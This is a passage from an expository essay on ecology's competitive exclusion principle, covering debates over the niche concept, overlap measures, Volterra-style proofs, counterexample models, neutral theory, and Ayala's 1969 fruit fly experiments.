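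Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin raised a related problem in a 1985 passage, quoted by Justus, that criticises the idea that evolution fits organisms into niches that already exist. They argued that people can divide up the external world in infinitely many ways, and that unless one of these ways is correct, the idea of a niche with no organism in it is meaningless.

Even if ecologists agree on which variables to measure, they still have to decide how wide a niche is. Take a habitat with seeds between 2 and 10 millimetres long. An ecologist could call that range one niche, four niches of 2 millimetres each, or sixteen of half a millimetre. If he first counts four species of seed-eating bird and then decides that there are four niches, the numbers match because he made them match. To predict how many species can live on the seeds, he would need a reason for choosing the width that did not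 depend on how many species he counted.

*Statistical Mechanics of Ecological Systems* (2015) acknowledges that there is no method for identifying in advance which niches favour coexistence. A shift in the meaning of "niche" has made this harder. Pocheville (2015), in *The Ecological Niche*, describes how ecologists first thought of a niche as a fixed place that existed before any species arrived, and later as something that competitive exclusion itself had to explain. If competition helps shape niches, nobody can work them out from the environment alone.

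### Does ecology need the niche?

Justus thinks the niche concept adds nothing to the theory it is supposed to support. The Lotka–Volterra equations have no term for a niche. Gause did describe species as competing for "vacant places", but Justus shows that Gause meant a number, the unfilled share of the carrying capacity, rather than a place in a community in Elton's sense.

Wakil and Justus (2022), in *The 'niche' in niche-based theorizing*, extend the argument to later theory. In 1967 Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins found a way to calculate a competition coefficient from what two species eat. Let $U_1(R)$ be the probability that an individual of species 1 takes a food item of size $R$ in a given time, and let $U_2(R)$ be the same for species 2. Then

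$$\alpha_{12}=\frac{\int U_1(R)\,U_2(R)\,dR}{\int U_1(R)^2\,dR}.$$

The top of the fraction measures how often a member of each species goes for the same food, and the bottom measures how often two members of species 1 do. If both species have bell-shaped feeding curves of the same height and the same width $H$, with peaks a distance $D$ apart, the formula simplifies to

$$\alpha = e^{-D^2/2H^2}.$$

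Suppose two seed-eating birds have feeding curves with a width $H$ of 2 millimetres. The coefficient is about 0.61 if the peaks are 2 millimetres apart and about 0.97 if they are half a millimetre apart. In the earlier example with carrying capacities of 100 and 90, both species could persist only if the coefficient was below 0.9, so the peaks here must be at least 0.92 millimetres apart. An ecologist who had watched the two species feed separately could predict that a difference of half a millimetre was too small for the weaker one to persist. The calculation assumes that the birds compete only for seeds and that the seed supply renews quickly, so it could be wrong if they also needed different nest sites.

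Wakil and Justus point out that MacArthur and Levins derived the coefficient from feeding alone, without using any concept of a niche. MacArthur and Levins called $H$, a measure of spread, "niche breadth", but they did not explain why it deserved the name more than other measures, such as the range that contains the middle half of the food items. Wakil and Justus conclude that ecologists should abandon the niche concept.

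Ecologists who define the niche by limiting factors disagree. Leibold and Frans, in *Re-revisiting the Niche Concept*, restate a theory that Mathew Leibold developed with Jonathan Chase, in which a niche has two parts. One is how a species' growth responds to its limiting factors, and the other is how the species changes those factors. *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle* (2019) gives this theory a general mathematical form, which in simplified notation is

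$$\frac{dN_i}{dt}=N_i\,g_i(R),\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=h(R)+\sum_i N_i\,q_i(R).$$

Here $N_i$ is the population of species $i$, and $R$ is the levels of all the limiting factors. The function $g_i$ gives the species' growth per individual at those levels, $h$ describes how the environment renews itself, and $q_i$ is the effect of one individual on the limiting factors. Two species have the same niche if they have the same $g$ and $q$.

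This definition shortens the endless list of possible differences, because only limiting factors count. To find out whether nitrogen limits two grasses, an ecologist can add nitrogen to some plots and see whether the grasses grow faster there. If they don't, a difference in how they use nitrogen is a poor explanation for their coexistence. The ecologist may still overlook a limiting factor, but anyone who proposes one is predicting that changing its level will change the plants' growth. The definition also answers Levins and Lewontin, since it does not require dividing the environment into compartments.

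Leibold and Frans add that the principle is a hypothesis about niches, not part of the definition of a niche. They describe a case in which biologists worked out the relevant differences before an experiment. In 2021, San Roman and Wagner used models of microbial metabolism to estimate how many species could live on a single carbon compound, such as a sugar. The average was about 30, because microbes break the compound down into other substances that different species can use. Dal Bello and colleagues found experimental support for this prediction the same year. An ecologist who counted only the sugar would have seen dozens of species sharing one resource, but the prediction was based on chemistry rather than on finding the species together.

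Justus also objects to the limiting-factor definition. To find the conditions in which a population neither grows nor shrinks, ecologists must already have a model of its growth, so they learn nothing new by calling those conditions a niche. Justus compares this to telling chemists that the key to their subject is the concept of matter.

He seems to be right that the word "niche" is unnecessary, but this does little to weaken the principle. An ecologist who has measured how two species respond to and affect their limiting factors can describe the test without mentioning niches. Van Valen, in *Domains, deduction, the predictive method, and Darwin*, states the principle without the word: two species cannot coexist indefinitely if the same processes regulate their density. The difficulty then is to establish that the processes are the same.

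Morrow defends the niche concept against a different part of Justus's criticism, that its definitions are inconsistent. Morrow sees them as different ways of modelling the same relationship between a population and its environment. One definition may describe a bird by its need for fish of a certain size, and another may describe the same bird by its role as a fish-eater. This explains why ecologists have so many definitions, but two ecologists who choose different models could still disagree about whether two species are complete competitors.

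### Measuring overlap

Instead of listing differences between two species, an ecologist can measure how strongly they hold each other back. The modern measure of niche overlap, usually written with the Greek letter rho, is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{12}\,\alpha_{21}}{\alpha_{11}\,\alpha_{22}}}.$$

In this formula each $\alpha$ is an absolute effect. $\alpha_{12}$ is the amount by which one more individual of species 2 reduces the growth of species 1, and $\alpha_{11}$ is the reduction caused by one more individual of species 1. $\alpha_{21}$ and $\alpha_{22}$ are the corresponding effects on species 2. The overlap is 0 if the two species do not affect each other, and 1 if individuals of each species reduce the other species' growth as much as their own. In the earlier example, where both relative coefficients are 0.8, the overlap is also 0.8.

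The measure belongs to a body of theory that Peter Chesson set out in 2000, which treats niche differences separately from differences in fitness, here meaning overall competitive ability. For the Lotka–Volterra equations, the condition for stable coexistence becomes

$$\rho<f<\frac{1}{\rho},$$

where $f$ is the ratio of the two species' competitive abilities. When the relative coefficients are equal, $f$ is the ratio of the carrying capacities. Carmel, Kunin and colleagues (2017) likewise separate niche overlap from competitive similarity. Two species coexist more easily if they have similar competitive abilities and less easily if they have similar niches, so it is not enough to ask how similar they are in general.

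Measuring how strongly two species compete largely avoids the problem that Begon and colleagues described, because it doesn't require knowing the reasons. If the species differ in a way nobody has thought of, and the difference weakens competition between them, the measured effects will already be lower. The exception is a difference that matters only under conditions other than those measured. For example, if one plant survives drought better, measurements from a wet year will miss it.

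The ecologist also does not need to prove that the overlap is exactly 1. Suppose he estimates it at 0.95, with a margin of error of 0.03, for two species with equal relative coefficients and carrying capacities of 100 and 90. The whole range, 0.92 to 0.98, is above 0.9, the limit for coexistence, so he can predict that one species will disappear. He still cannot show that any two species are complete competitors, but if the equations are correct, he can identify some that are too similar to coexist.

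Whether the measure is circular depends on how the four effects are estimated. An ecologist can grow individuals of two annual plant species among varying numbers of their own and the other species, then count the seeds they produce. The effects can be calculated from the drop in seed production for each extra neighbour after a season or so, long before either species could exclude the other. Leibold and Frans cite Kraft and colleagues (2015) as an example of measuring niche and fitness differences between plants in the field.

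Kraft and colleagues also compared these differences with commonly measured plant traits. They found six significant correlations between traits and fitness differences, but none between any single trait and the niche differences that favour coexistence. An ecologist who finds two plants living together and notices that one has deeper roots may therefore be wrong to conclude that the roots explain their coexistence. A visible difference between two species may instead make exclusion more likely.

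The measure is circular if the ecologist works out the effects from the coexistence he wants to explain. Suppose he finds two fish species in a lake at steady populations of 78 and 28, and knows that they would level off at 100 and 90 if each lived alone. Assuming that the mixture is in equilibrium, he can solve the Lotka–Volterra equations for the relative coefficients:

$$\alpha_{12}=\frac{100-78}{28}\approx 0.8,\qquad \alpha_{21}=\frac{90-28}{78}\approx 0.8.$$

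This gives an overlap of about 0.8, which is low enough for coexistence. But he chose that number to fit the fact that the fish coexist, so it is not independent evidence of why they do.

The same danger arises with joint species distribution models, which are statistical models fitted to records of which species live at which sites. After accounting for environment and location, researchers may interpret the remaining associations between species as signs of how they interact. If an ecologist infers weak competition from frequent co-occurrence, and then uses weak competition to explain that co-occurrence, the reasoning is circular and doesn't test the explanation.

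Leibold and Frans show that such distribution patterns can establish little about competition. Two species that are common at opposite ends of an environmental gradient might need different conditions and not compete at all, or their needs might overlap, with weak competition between them. They might even both do best at the same end, with one driving the other out of it. In data on freshwater fish from Ontario, the model could not assign most of the variation it explained to environment, location or associations between species alone.

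Even a separately measured overlap describes only how strongly two species compete, not why, so two species that eat different food but poison each other could have an overlap of 1. Pairs of species may also behave differently when other species are present. Leibold and Frans cite work by Chang and colleagues (2023), who found that species that competed strongly in pairs could still coexist in communities of up to 24 species. A prediction based only on pairs could therefore be wrong, which suggests that it is not a tautology.

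### Peters and "survival of the fittest"

In 1976, the ecologist Robert Peters made the best-known charge that natural selection and competitive exclusion are tautologies. If "the fittest" means those that survive, then "the fittest survive" predicts nothing. Competitive exclusion also predicts nothing if ecologists infer from species' coexistence that their niches differ.

According to *Tautology 3*, an essay on the history of this argument, Peters took his standards for a scientific theory from the logical positivists, philosophers who sharply distinguished truths of logic from claims that observation can check. He thought natural selection was useful but explained nothing because it was a tautology. The essay objects that he confused the principle of natural selection with the whole theory of evolution. The botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins had replied in 1977 that evolutionary theory also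 makes claims about the history of life, which evidence could contradict. Ecologists could similarly reply that even if the competitive exclusion principle were a tautology, observation could still test whether a particular food supply limits two particular species.

A more direct reply is that fitness is a disposition, a tendency to do something under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Wilkins (1997) explains in *Evolution and Philosophy* that for Darwin the fit were those that could be expected to survive because of their adaptations. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor is no fitter than the other was, so fitness and survival cannot be the same.

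This reply did not end the dispute. *The structure of evolution by natural selection* (2005) argues that people had stopped discussing the tautology problem without solving it, and that six common reasons for thinking it solved are inadequate. Brady (1982), in *Dogma and Doubt*, thought that critics and defenders of natural selection were failing to communicate. The reply does show that "the fittest survive" need not be true by definition, but a biologist whose only evidence that an animal was fit is that it survived is still reasoning in a circle.

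For niches, the reply works best when applied to competition coefficients. Robins and blackbirds may have a definite tendency to hold each other back even if they live on different continents, just as a glass on a shelf is fragile. The niche in general is harder to treat this way. Wakil and Justus point out that fitness has its own symbols in the equations of population genetics, while the niche has none in the equations of ecology. If two variants of a gene have frequencies $p$ and $q$, selection changes $p$ in one generation by

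$$\Delta p=\frac{pq\,[\,p(w_{11}-w_{12})+q(w_{12}-w_{22})\,]}{\bar{w}}.$$

The three $w$'s with subscripts are the fitnesses of individuals with two copies of the first variant, one copy of each, and two copies of the second, and $\bar{w}$ is the average fitness. If the variants are equally common and the fitnesses are 1, 1 and 0.9, the first variant rises from 50 to about 51.3 percent. This is a real prediction if the biologist estimated the fitnesses without using the rise, for instance from the animals' camouflage. If he calculated them from the rise, he is in the same position as the ecologist with the 78 and 28 fish.

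The comparison with fitness is limited. A biologist testing natural selection needs to show that one variant is better suited to its environment than another, whereas an ecologist testing Hardin's principle in its original form needs to show that two species do not differ, which Begon and colleagues said nobody can prove. The ecologist can get round this only by measuring the overlap between the species and setting a threshold in advance.

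The other limit is that chance can keep a disposition from showing. A fitter animal can die young, and in a small population the better competitor can die out by chance, but Hardin wrote that complete competitors "cannot" coexist. If competitive exclusion is a tendency, one mixed culture in which both species last a long time is weak evidence against it. An ecologist would need to set up many cultures of the same two species and see how often both survive.

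## What do the mathematical proofs establish?

Mathematicians have proved several theorems called competitive exclusion, based on different assumptions about how populations grow. Some rule out any coexistence of two species, while others rule out only coexistence at steady numbers.

### Volterra's proof

Volterra (1928), in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species living together*, considered two species that eat the same food. While food is plentiful, they multiply at rates of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ per individual. As their numbers $N_1$ and $N_2$ rise, they use up the food. Volterra wrote $F(N_1,N_2)$ for the total reduction in food, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for how strongly a given reduction slows each species:

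$$\frac{dN_1}{dt}=N_1(\varepsilon_1-\gamma_1F),\qquad \frac{dN_2}{dt}=N_2(\varepsilon_2-\gamma_2F).$$

The exact form of $F$ hardly matters. It has to be zero in an empty habitat and rise without limit as either species increases, and it has to be the same $F$ in both equations. Divide each equation by its own $N$ and its own $\gamma$:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1}\frac{d\ln N_1}{dt}=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\gamma_1}-F,\qquad \frac{1}{\gamma_2}\frac{d\ln N_2}{dt}=\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\gamma_2}-F.$$

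Subtracting one from the other removes $F$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{\ln N_1}{\gamma_1}-\frac{\ln N_2}{\gamma_2}\right)=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\gamma_1}-\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\gamma_2}.$$

The right-hand side is a constant. If it is positive, the expression in brackets grows without limit. Species 1 cannot grow without limit, because a large enough $F$ makes its growth rate negative. So $\ln N_2$ must keep falling, and species 2 declines towards zero.

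Suppose both $\gamma$s are 1 and the two $\varepsilon$s are 1.00 and 0.99. The ratio of species 1 to species 2 then grows by a factor of $e^{0.01t}$, and it becomes a million times larger after

$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{0.01}\approx 1{,}380$$

units of time. Hardin's two bank accounts took about a hundred times as long because their rates differed by about a hundredth as much.

The winner is the species with the higher $\varepsilon/\gamma$, which is not necessarily the one that breeds faster. When food is plentiful, a species with $\varepsilon=2$ and $\gamma=2$ multiplies nearly twice as fast as one with $\varepsilon=1.1$ and $\gamma=1$, but it loses because its ratio is 1 and its competitor's is 1.1. The ratio is the reduction in food at which a species stops growing, so a species with a higher ratio can live on less food. Ecologists call the lowest resource level at which a population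 growing alone can maintain itself R* (R-star). The species with the lowest R* therefore wins, which gives an exact meaning to Hardin's vague condition that one species "multiplies faster".

Volterra's equations are a special case of the Lotka–Volterra equations if $F$ is a weighted sum of the two populations. The competition coefficients then multiply to 1, so the range of conditions that allows coexistence disappears. Kang, Niu and Wang (2024), in *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems*, point out that modellers usually choose these coefficients freely and so tacitly assume that the species have more than one resource. In the earlier example, where both coefficients were 0.8, something besides a single shared food must have been limiting the two species.

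Robert Armstrong and Richard McGehee's *Competitive Exclusion* (1980), which has the same title as Cole's letter, lists the biological assumptions in Volterra's proof:

- The number of individuals is all that matters about a population, whatever their ages or condition.
- The species affect each other only through the resource.
- The habitat is the same everywhere.
- Every unit of the resource is alike.
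- Conditions are constant, and populations respond to them without delay.

Volterra also assumed that growth increases linearly with the amount of resource. Without some of these assumptions, both species can persist. For example, J. Haigh and John Maynard Smith showed in 1972 that two predators can coexist on one prey species if they eat it at different stages of its life.

### More species than limiting factors

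In the 1960s Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins extended the result to several resources, arguing that $n$ species cannot coexist on fewer than $n$ resources. In 1970 Simon Levin replaced "resources" with the broader idea of limiting factors, which can include predators as well as food.

Three plants that depend on nitrogen and phosphorus show how the argument works. Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts of the two nutrients, and suppose that in suitable units the plants grow per individual at these rates:

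- Plant A: $2x+y-8$
- Plant B: $x+2y-7$
- Plant C: $x+y-4.9$

In a steady mixture of all three plants, every growth rate must be zero. A and B have zero growth together only at $x=3$ and $y=2$, but at those levels C grows at a rate of 0.1. Three equations in two unknowns have a solution only by coincidence.

Because these growth rates are straight-line functions, Volterra's subtraction also works here. Add the rates for A and B and take away three times the rate for C. The nutrients cancel, leaving

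$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\ln N_A+\ln N_B-3\ln N_C\right)=-8-7+14.7=-0.3.$$

The quantity $N_AN_B/N_C^3$ therefore keeps shrinking, whatever happens to the nutrients. C cannot grow without limit, so $N_AN_B$ must fall towards zero, and the three plants cannot all stay common. If C needed 5.1 instead of 4.9, the constant would be $+0.3$ and C would die out.

McGehee and Armstrong (1977), in *Some Mathematical Problems Concerning the Ecological Principle of Competitive Exclusion*, proved that this holds whenever species outnumber factors and growth rates are linear functions of those factors. They use "exclusion" in a sense weaker than extinction, to mean that the populations have no tendency to return to a state in which every species is present. If C's constant were exactly 5, no plant would be driven out, but nothing would restore the mixture after a disturbance.

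Straight-line growth is unrealistic, since a fox can eat only so many rabbits in a day however many there are. McGehee and Armstrong showed that one part of the result holds without this assumption: fewer than $n$ factors can never support $n$ species at a stable steady state. Suppose that two species did have such a state on a single factor. A tiny rise in one species' death rate should then move the steady state only slightly, just as tilting a bowl a little slightly shifts where a marble comes to rest in it. But both populations can hold steady only if their births match their deaths at exactly the same level of the factor, and even the tiniest change in one death rate can make those levels differ. The steady state would then disappear, so it could not have been stable.

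MacArthur and Levins had called this kind of coexistence "infinitely unlikely". Armstrong and McGehee drew the stronger conclusion that it cannot be stable.

### Coexistence through boom and bust

Populations do not have to settle at steady numbers. In 1974 A. L. Koch ran a computer simulation in which two predators lived on one prey species indefinitely while the numbers of all three rose and fell. Armstrong and McGehee explain the mechanism with an example in which predator 1 grows at $0.15R/(R+50)-0.1$ per individual and predator 2 at $0.00099R-0.11$, where $R$ is the density of prey:

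| Prey density | Growth of predator 1 | Growth of predator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.025 | −0.061 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.011 |
| 150 | +0.013 | +0.039 |
| 250 | +0.025 | +0.138 |

Predator 1 needs a prey density of 100 to maintain itself, and predator 2 needs about 110. If the prey stayed at a steady level, predator 1 would drive out predator 2. But when predator 1 lives alone with the prey, their numbers cycle, because the predators multiply until the prey crash, then starve until the prey recover.

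For simplicity, suppose that when predator 1 is common, the prey spend half their time at a density of 50 and half at 250, for an average of 150. Predator 1 loses 0.025 at the low density and gains 0.025 at the high one, so it breaks even. Predator 2 makes much better use of the high density and gains nearly 0.04 on average, so it can invade. When predator 2 is common, it holds the prey at about 110, which is enough for predator 1 to recover.

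This requires both a growth curve that levels off and prey numbers that fluctuate. If predator 1's growth also rose in a straight line with prey numbers, it would have no net growth at an average of exactly 100 prey, with or without cycles, and predator 2 could never invade.

The usual test of coexistence is whether each species can grow from low numbers. This is not quite enough, because three competitors described by Robert May and W. J. Leonard in 1975 always recover from low numbers but fall closer to zero each time. McGehee and Armstrong therefore proved a stronger result for two predators and one prey. With suitable constants, the three populations enter and never leave a range of values in which none of them is close to zero. By 1975, J. Zicarelli had already extended the result to any number of predators on one prey.

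A defender of the principle can fairly reply that the two predators are not complete competitors, because one does better when prey are scarce and the other when they are plentiful. The example is therefore consistent with Hardin's statement that complete competitors cannot coexist, but it contradicts the more general claim that $n$ species need $n$ resources. The general claim also fails if we count limiting factors instead of resources. In Levin's scheme, the prey's density and growth rate count as two limiting factors, which would be enough for two predators, but Zicarelli's proof allows any number of predators to coexist on the same two factors.

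In 1961 Hutchinson described the theory as "analytically true and in a certain sense tautological", and thought ecologists could trust it for that reason. Mathematicians later showed, using mathematics alone, that it is false as a general claim about species and resources, so calling it a tautology did not mean that anyone had proved it.

Armstrong and McGehee proved that exclusion does hold without assuming linear growth or steady population sizes if the species share a single non-living resource, such as space or a mineral nutrient, and the amount left over depends directly on how much the organisms are using. The species with the lowest R* then displaces all the others. If the resource is below the lowest R*, every species declines until the resource recovers. Once the resource is above that level, it never falls back below it, so the species with the lowest R* keeps growing and takes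 up the resource until the others can no longer maintain themselves. The theorem requires that more resource always means faster growth and that no two species tie for the lowest R*. It also applies to the long-run behaviour of a simple model of a chemostat, a laboratory vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients and a steady outflow of culture.

### Nearly identical species

Real species are never known to be exactly alike, so a theorem about exact sameness is hard to apply. In 2006, Géza Meszéna and colleagues proposed a version that avoids this difficulty. As Pásztor, Barabás and Meszéna summarise it in *Competitive exclusion and evolution*, two different species that respond to their environment, or affect it, in nearly the same way can coexist only in a narrow range of external conditions.

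The condition for coexistence given earlier, $\rho<f<1/\rho$, allows a narrower range of $f$, the ratio of the species' competitive abilities, as niche overlap $\rho$ increases. With an overlap of 0.8, both species persist if $f$ is between 0.8 and 1.25. With an overlap of 0.99, $f$ has to be between 0.99 and about 1.01. If a slightly warmer summer permanently gave one species a 2 percent advantage, it would exclude the other at an overlap of 0.99, but both would persist at 0.8.

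This version of the principle is easier to test than Hardin's. An ecologist who has measured a high overlap can predict that small changes in temperature or food will eliminate one of the species, and then make those changes in the laboratory.

Pásztor and colleagues replied to the ecologist Mark McPeek, in whose 2019 model two competitors evolved until they were ecologically identical and then persisted together. They reran his model with a number describing one species' variability raised from 30 to 31. The two species still evolved towards the same way of life, but one died out. The same happened when they kept the original numbers and started one species closer to the final state than the other.

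Pásztor and colleagues accept that two identical species could persist side by side, even in a changing environment, since any change would affect both equally. But they object that a single mutation with a slight advantage would end this coexistence. They suspect that many pairs of species that look identical have hidden differences. Hardin's imaginary ecologist suspected the same only because both species survived, whereas Pásztor and colleagues have also shown how precisely the conditions must match for identical species to evolve in such a model. This result is still evidence about a model, and it does not identify the hidden difference between any two real species.

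### Models said to break the principle

Some researchers claim to have found mathematical exceptions to the principle. Each of their models drops one of the assumptions of Volterra's proof, so none of them contradicts it.

Wang and Liu (2019), in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*, drop the assumption that species affect each other only through the resource, which would make growth depend on the resource alone. In their model, a consumer that meets a prey item forms a "chasing pair" with it, which ends when the consumer catches the prey or the prey escapes. With chasing pairs alone, one of two consumer species still dies out. But if a second consumer of the same species can join the chase, both species can persist at steady numbers on one kind of prey, even if one has a death rate 8 percent higher than the other.

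The likely reason is that members of a common species get in each other's way. In the simulations, two hunters after the same prey catch it no faster than one would, so each gets less food for the time it spends hunting. A rare species wastes less effort this way, which helps it recover. Each species therefore limits itself in a way it does not limit its rival, and most ecologists would expect such species to coexist.

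Whether this breaks the principle depends on whether one counts resources or limiting factors. The model has two consumers and one resource, but each species is also limited by crowding among its own members. Kang and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the chasing model, describe it as breaking the principle in its original context. They say that they leave out definitions of the principle in terms of limiting factors. They also report a similar model in which consumers of the same species interfere with each other, and hundreds of species can live on one resource.

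Kang and colleagues take a different view of cross-feeding, in which microbes live on substances that other microbes excrete. They conclude that cross-feeding obeys the principle once one counts the excreted substances as resources. Counting them is reasonable because a chemist can identify these substances whether or not the microbes coexist.

Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2012), in *A mechanistic verification of the competitive exclusion principle*, drop the assumption that the populations are well mixed. Their model is a grid of six-sided cells, each with room for one plant. A plant lives for one time step and sends offspring into only some of the neighbouring cells. If both species try to enter the same cell, species 1 always wins. The two species still persist in equal numbers from some starting positions, because the offspring of species 2 move through gaps that species 1 leaves.

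This outcome occurs only on grids with an even number of cells along each side, and a different starting position can lead to exclusion instead. Few real meadows are likely to meet such conditions, but the model shows that a species can win every direct contest and still fail to eliminate a rival that can avoid them.

Kalmykov and Kalmykov responded by rewording the principle. In their version, exclusion follows if every individual of the weaker species, in every attempt to use any limiting resource, meets an individual of the stronger species and loses, "all other things being equal". This version is much harder to refute than Hardin's, but only because its conditions nearly contain the conclusion. A species whose members lose every attempt to obtain something they need will die out. Adding conditions to a theorem can rule out every counterexample, but it can also leave the theorem with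 almost no predictions.

### Exact equality and chance

Volterra's proof does not cover the case where the two species have exactly the same $\varepsilon/\gamma$. The right-hand side of his final equation is then zero, and both species persist in whatever mixture they reach. He left this case out because he considered its probability "infinitesimally small". Hardin ruled out the same case with the axiom of inequality.

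Mathematicians often justify this by saying that exact ties have "measure zero", meaning that a number picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of matching another. But evolution does not produce growth rates at random. In 1976 R. H. Whittaker and Simon Levin suggested that it might push competing species towards the same values, though they still expected random disturbances to break up the resulting coexistence.

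The ecologist Stephen Hubbell set out neutral theory in a 2001 book. The theory assumes that all individuals at one level of the food web, such as the trees in a forest, have the same chances of reproducing, dying and migrating, whatever their species. If this were exactly true, the axiom of inequality would be false for those species.

Even when two species are perfectly equal, chance alone eventually eliminates one of them. In a simple model, one individual dies at a time and the offspring of a randomly chosen individual replaces it. If the two species start with equal numbers in a community of $J$ individuals, the average time until one disappears is about $0.69J$ lifetimes, or 69 lifetimes for 100 individuals and 690,000 for a million.

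A small advantage may therefore matter a lot or very little, depending on the size of the community. Suppose each individual of one species in this model is 1 percent more likely to reproduce than each individual of the other. Starting from equal numbers, the favored species wins about 62 percent of the time in a community of 100 and about 99 percent of the time in a community of 1,000. The axiom of inequality implies that the species differ, but not that the difference decides which one survives.

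Taken literally, the axiom is almost impossible to refute, because no measurement is precise enough to show that two rates are exactly equal. But an ecologist can test whether two species differ enough to affect which one wins, by setting up many identical cultures with equal numbers of both. If the species are effectively equal, each should win about half the time. If one wins nearly every time, the difference is large enough to matter.

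Field data have not settled whether species really are equal. Neutral theory, which assumes they are, fits many records of how common or rare each species in a community is. But Kang and colleagues report that the model with interference among consumers, which does not require species to be equal, also fits such records for plankton, birds and bats. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that species are equal.

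Chance also creates a problem for the word "cannot" in "complete competitors cannot coexist". According to Armstrong and McGehee, Cole objected in 1960 that every species with a finite population will eventually die out through random fluctuations. If "cannot coexist" means only that one species will disappear some day, the claim is true of any two species, including robins and oak trees. To distinguish complete competitors from other species, the principle has to concern how soon exclusion happens, or whether the populations tend to recover.

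### How long exclusion takes

In *Using exclusion rate to unify niche and neutral perspectives on coexistence* (2017), Carmel, Suprunenko and colleagues suggest measuring how fast exclusion happens, not only whether it happens. They define the exclusion rate as 1 divided by the expected time until one species dies out, so an expected time of 50 years gives a rate of 0.02 per year.

In Carmel and colleagues' model of two species and two resources, exclusion is faster if the species use the resources in more similar proportions, and slower if they are more evenly matched in overall ability. Close relatives are often alike in both respects. When Carmel and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of species in which the two kinds of similarity were correlated, exclusion was fastest among moderately similar pairs and very slow among nearly identical ones.

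If Carmel and colleagues are right, two nearly identical species living together may be only at the start of a slow exclusion, although ecologists have often expected the most similar species to exclude each other fastest. Finding them together therefore does not show whether they will coexist permanently. When the researchers added chance events to the model, even pairs that would otherwise have coexisted permanently sometimes lost a species, and in the smallest populations coexistence could not be distinguished from slow exclusion.

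Pedruski, Fussmann and Gonzalez (2015), in *Predicting the outcome of competition when fitness inequality is variable*, simulated pairs of species that certainly had the same niche, because both lived only on one mineral nutrient. They varied the starting number of each species, from 1 to 512 individuals, and the gap between the two species' R* values. Births and deaths involved chance. They ran each combination 100 times for 20,000 steps, each corresponding to a day for the plankton they had in mind.

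When growth was fast and the starting populations were not tiny, the species with the lower R* won almost every time. When growth was slow, both species were sometimes still present at the end, even when one's R* was about 22 percent higher. The species with the higher R* won in 0 to 34 percent of the runs, depending on the settings.

The constants in the slow-growth simulations explain why both species could last so long. Take R* values of 1.30 and 1.58. Once the better species has brought the nutrient down to 1.30, the other shrinks by only about 0.093 percent a day. At that rate, its population takes

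$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{0.00093}\approx 14{,}900$$

days, or about 41 years, to fall to a millionth of its size. A biologist who watched a culture like this for ten years would see two complete competitors living together, although nothing was wrong with the theorem or with the claim that they shared a niche.

Ecologists could easily use slow exclusion as another excuse for any result that contradicts the principle. To use it fairly, they have to calculate the expected time to exclusion from growth rates measured in each species alone, before the two meet. If the calculation gives 200 days and both species are still thriving after 2,000, slow exclusion is no longer a good explanation for their coexistence.

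### From a theorem to a prediction

Observations cannot falsify any of these theorems, because they establish only what follows if their conditions hold. To predict that one of two real species will die out, an ecologist must also claim that the species meet those conditions and that one of them actually has an advantage. Hardin's strong form includes both of these factual claims, and observations can count against them.

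Suppose a biologist grows two algae in a chemostat and believes that phosphate is the only thing limiting them. She has found clearly different R* values by measuring each species alone, and has calculated that one should disappear within 200 days. After 2,000 days both are still common. The theorem still holds, so at least one of her beliefs about the chemostat must be false.

She has a short list of things to check, whereas Hardin's ecologist could say only that the species must differ somehow. She can add nitrogen to see whether it speeds up the growth of either species, look for algae clinging to the glass where the outflow doesn't reach them, count both populations every day to see whether they cycle, and test whether either species releases a substance that slows its own growth. If every check is negative and she has measured the R* values correctly, she will have to question whether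 equations of this kind describe these algae at all.

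## Did the fruit fly experiments refute the principle?

In a 1969 *Nature* article titled "Experimental Invalidation of the Principle of Competitive Exclusion", the geneticist Francisco Ayala claimed to have refuted the principle. He had kept two species of fruit fly together in milk bottles, apparently on the same food, and neither had died out. Hardin had predicted that believers would respond to such a result by saying that the two species must differ somehow. Several biologists defended the principle in *Nature* over the next three years, some with better arguments than the one Hardin had predicted.

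### Two flies in a milk bottle

The two species were *Drosophila serrata*, from New Guinea, and *D. pseudoobscura*, from California. Ayala (1969), in *Genetic polymorphism and interspecific competitive ability in Drosophila*, described how he kept them at 25 °C for a related experiment, and he probably used much the same routine for the *Nature* experiment. He put 300 adults of each species into a half-pint milk bottle with a 2-centimetre layer of cream of wheat and molasses. Every week he put the flies to sleep with ether, counted them and moved them to a fresh bottle. He kept each old bottle for five weeks so that the eggs in it could develop, and added the young flies to the adults as they emerged. Every population therefore received the same limited amount of food each week.

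At 25 °C, *D. serrata* usually won, and *D. pseudoobscura* had disappeared from seven of the twelve populations by week 12. Ranganath and Krishnamurthy (1973) report the opposite result at 19 °C in *Competitive coexistence is not an invalidation but an extension of the Gause principle*. The *Nature* experiment used an intermediate temperature, 23.5 °C, at which both species lasted for many generations.

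Ayala, Gilpin and Ehrenfeld (1973), in *Competition between species*, give the average numbers of flies. Ayala had used two strains of *D. pseudoobscura*, called AR and CH, which differ in the arrangement of one chromosome:

| Strain of *D. pseudoobscura* | *D. pseudoobscura* alone | *D. pseudoobscura* in the mixture | *D. serrata* alone | *D. serrata* in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 664 | 252 | 1,251 | 278 |
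| CH | 603 | 132 | 1,251 | 549 |

Each species was much less common in the mixture than on its own, so they were clearly holding each other back. Ayala also had an argument that they were not avoiding competition by using different resources. If two species live on exactly the same resources, one can take only what the other gives up. When the first falls to 40 percent of the number it reaches alone, the second should reach about 60 percent of its own. If they use partly different resources, the two percentages should add up to more than 100. For the AR strain, they add up to far less:

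$$\frac{252}{664}+\frac{278}{1251}\approx 0.38+0.22=0.60.$$

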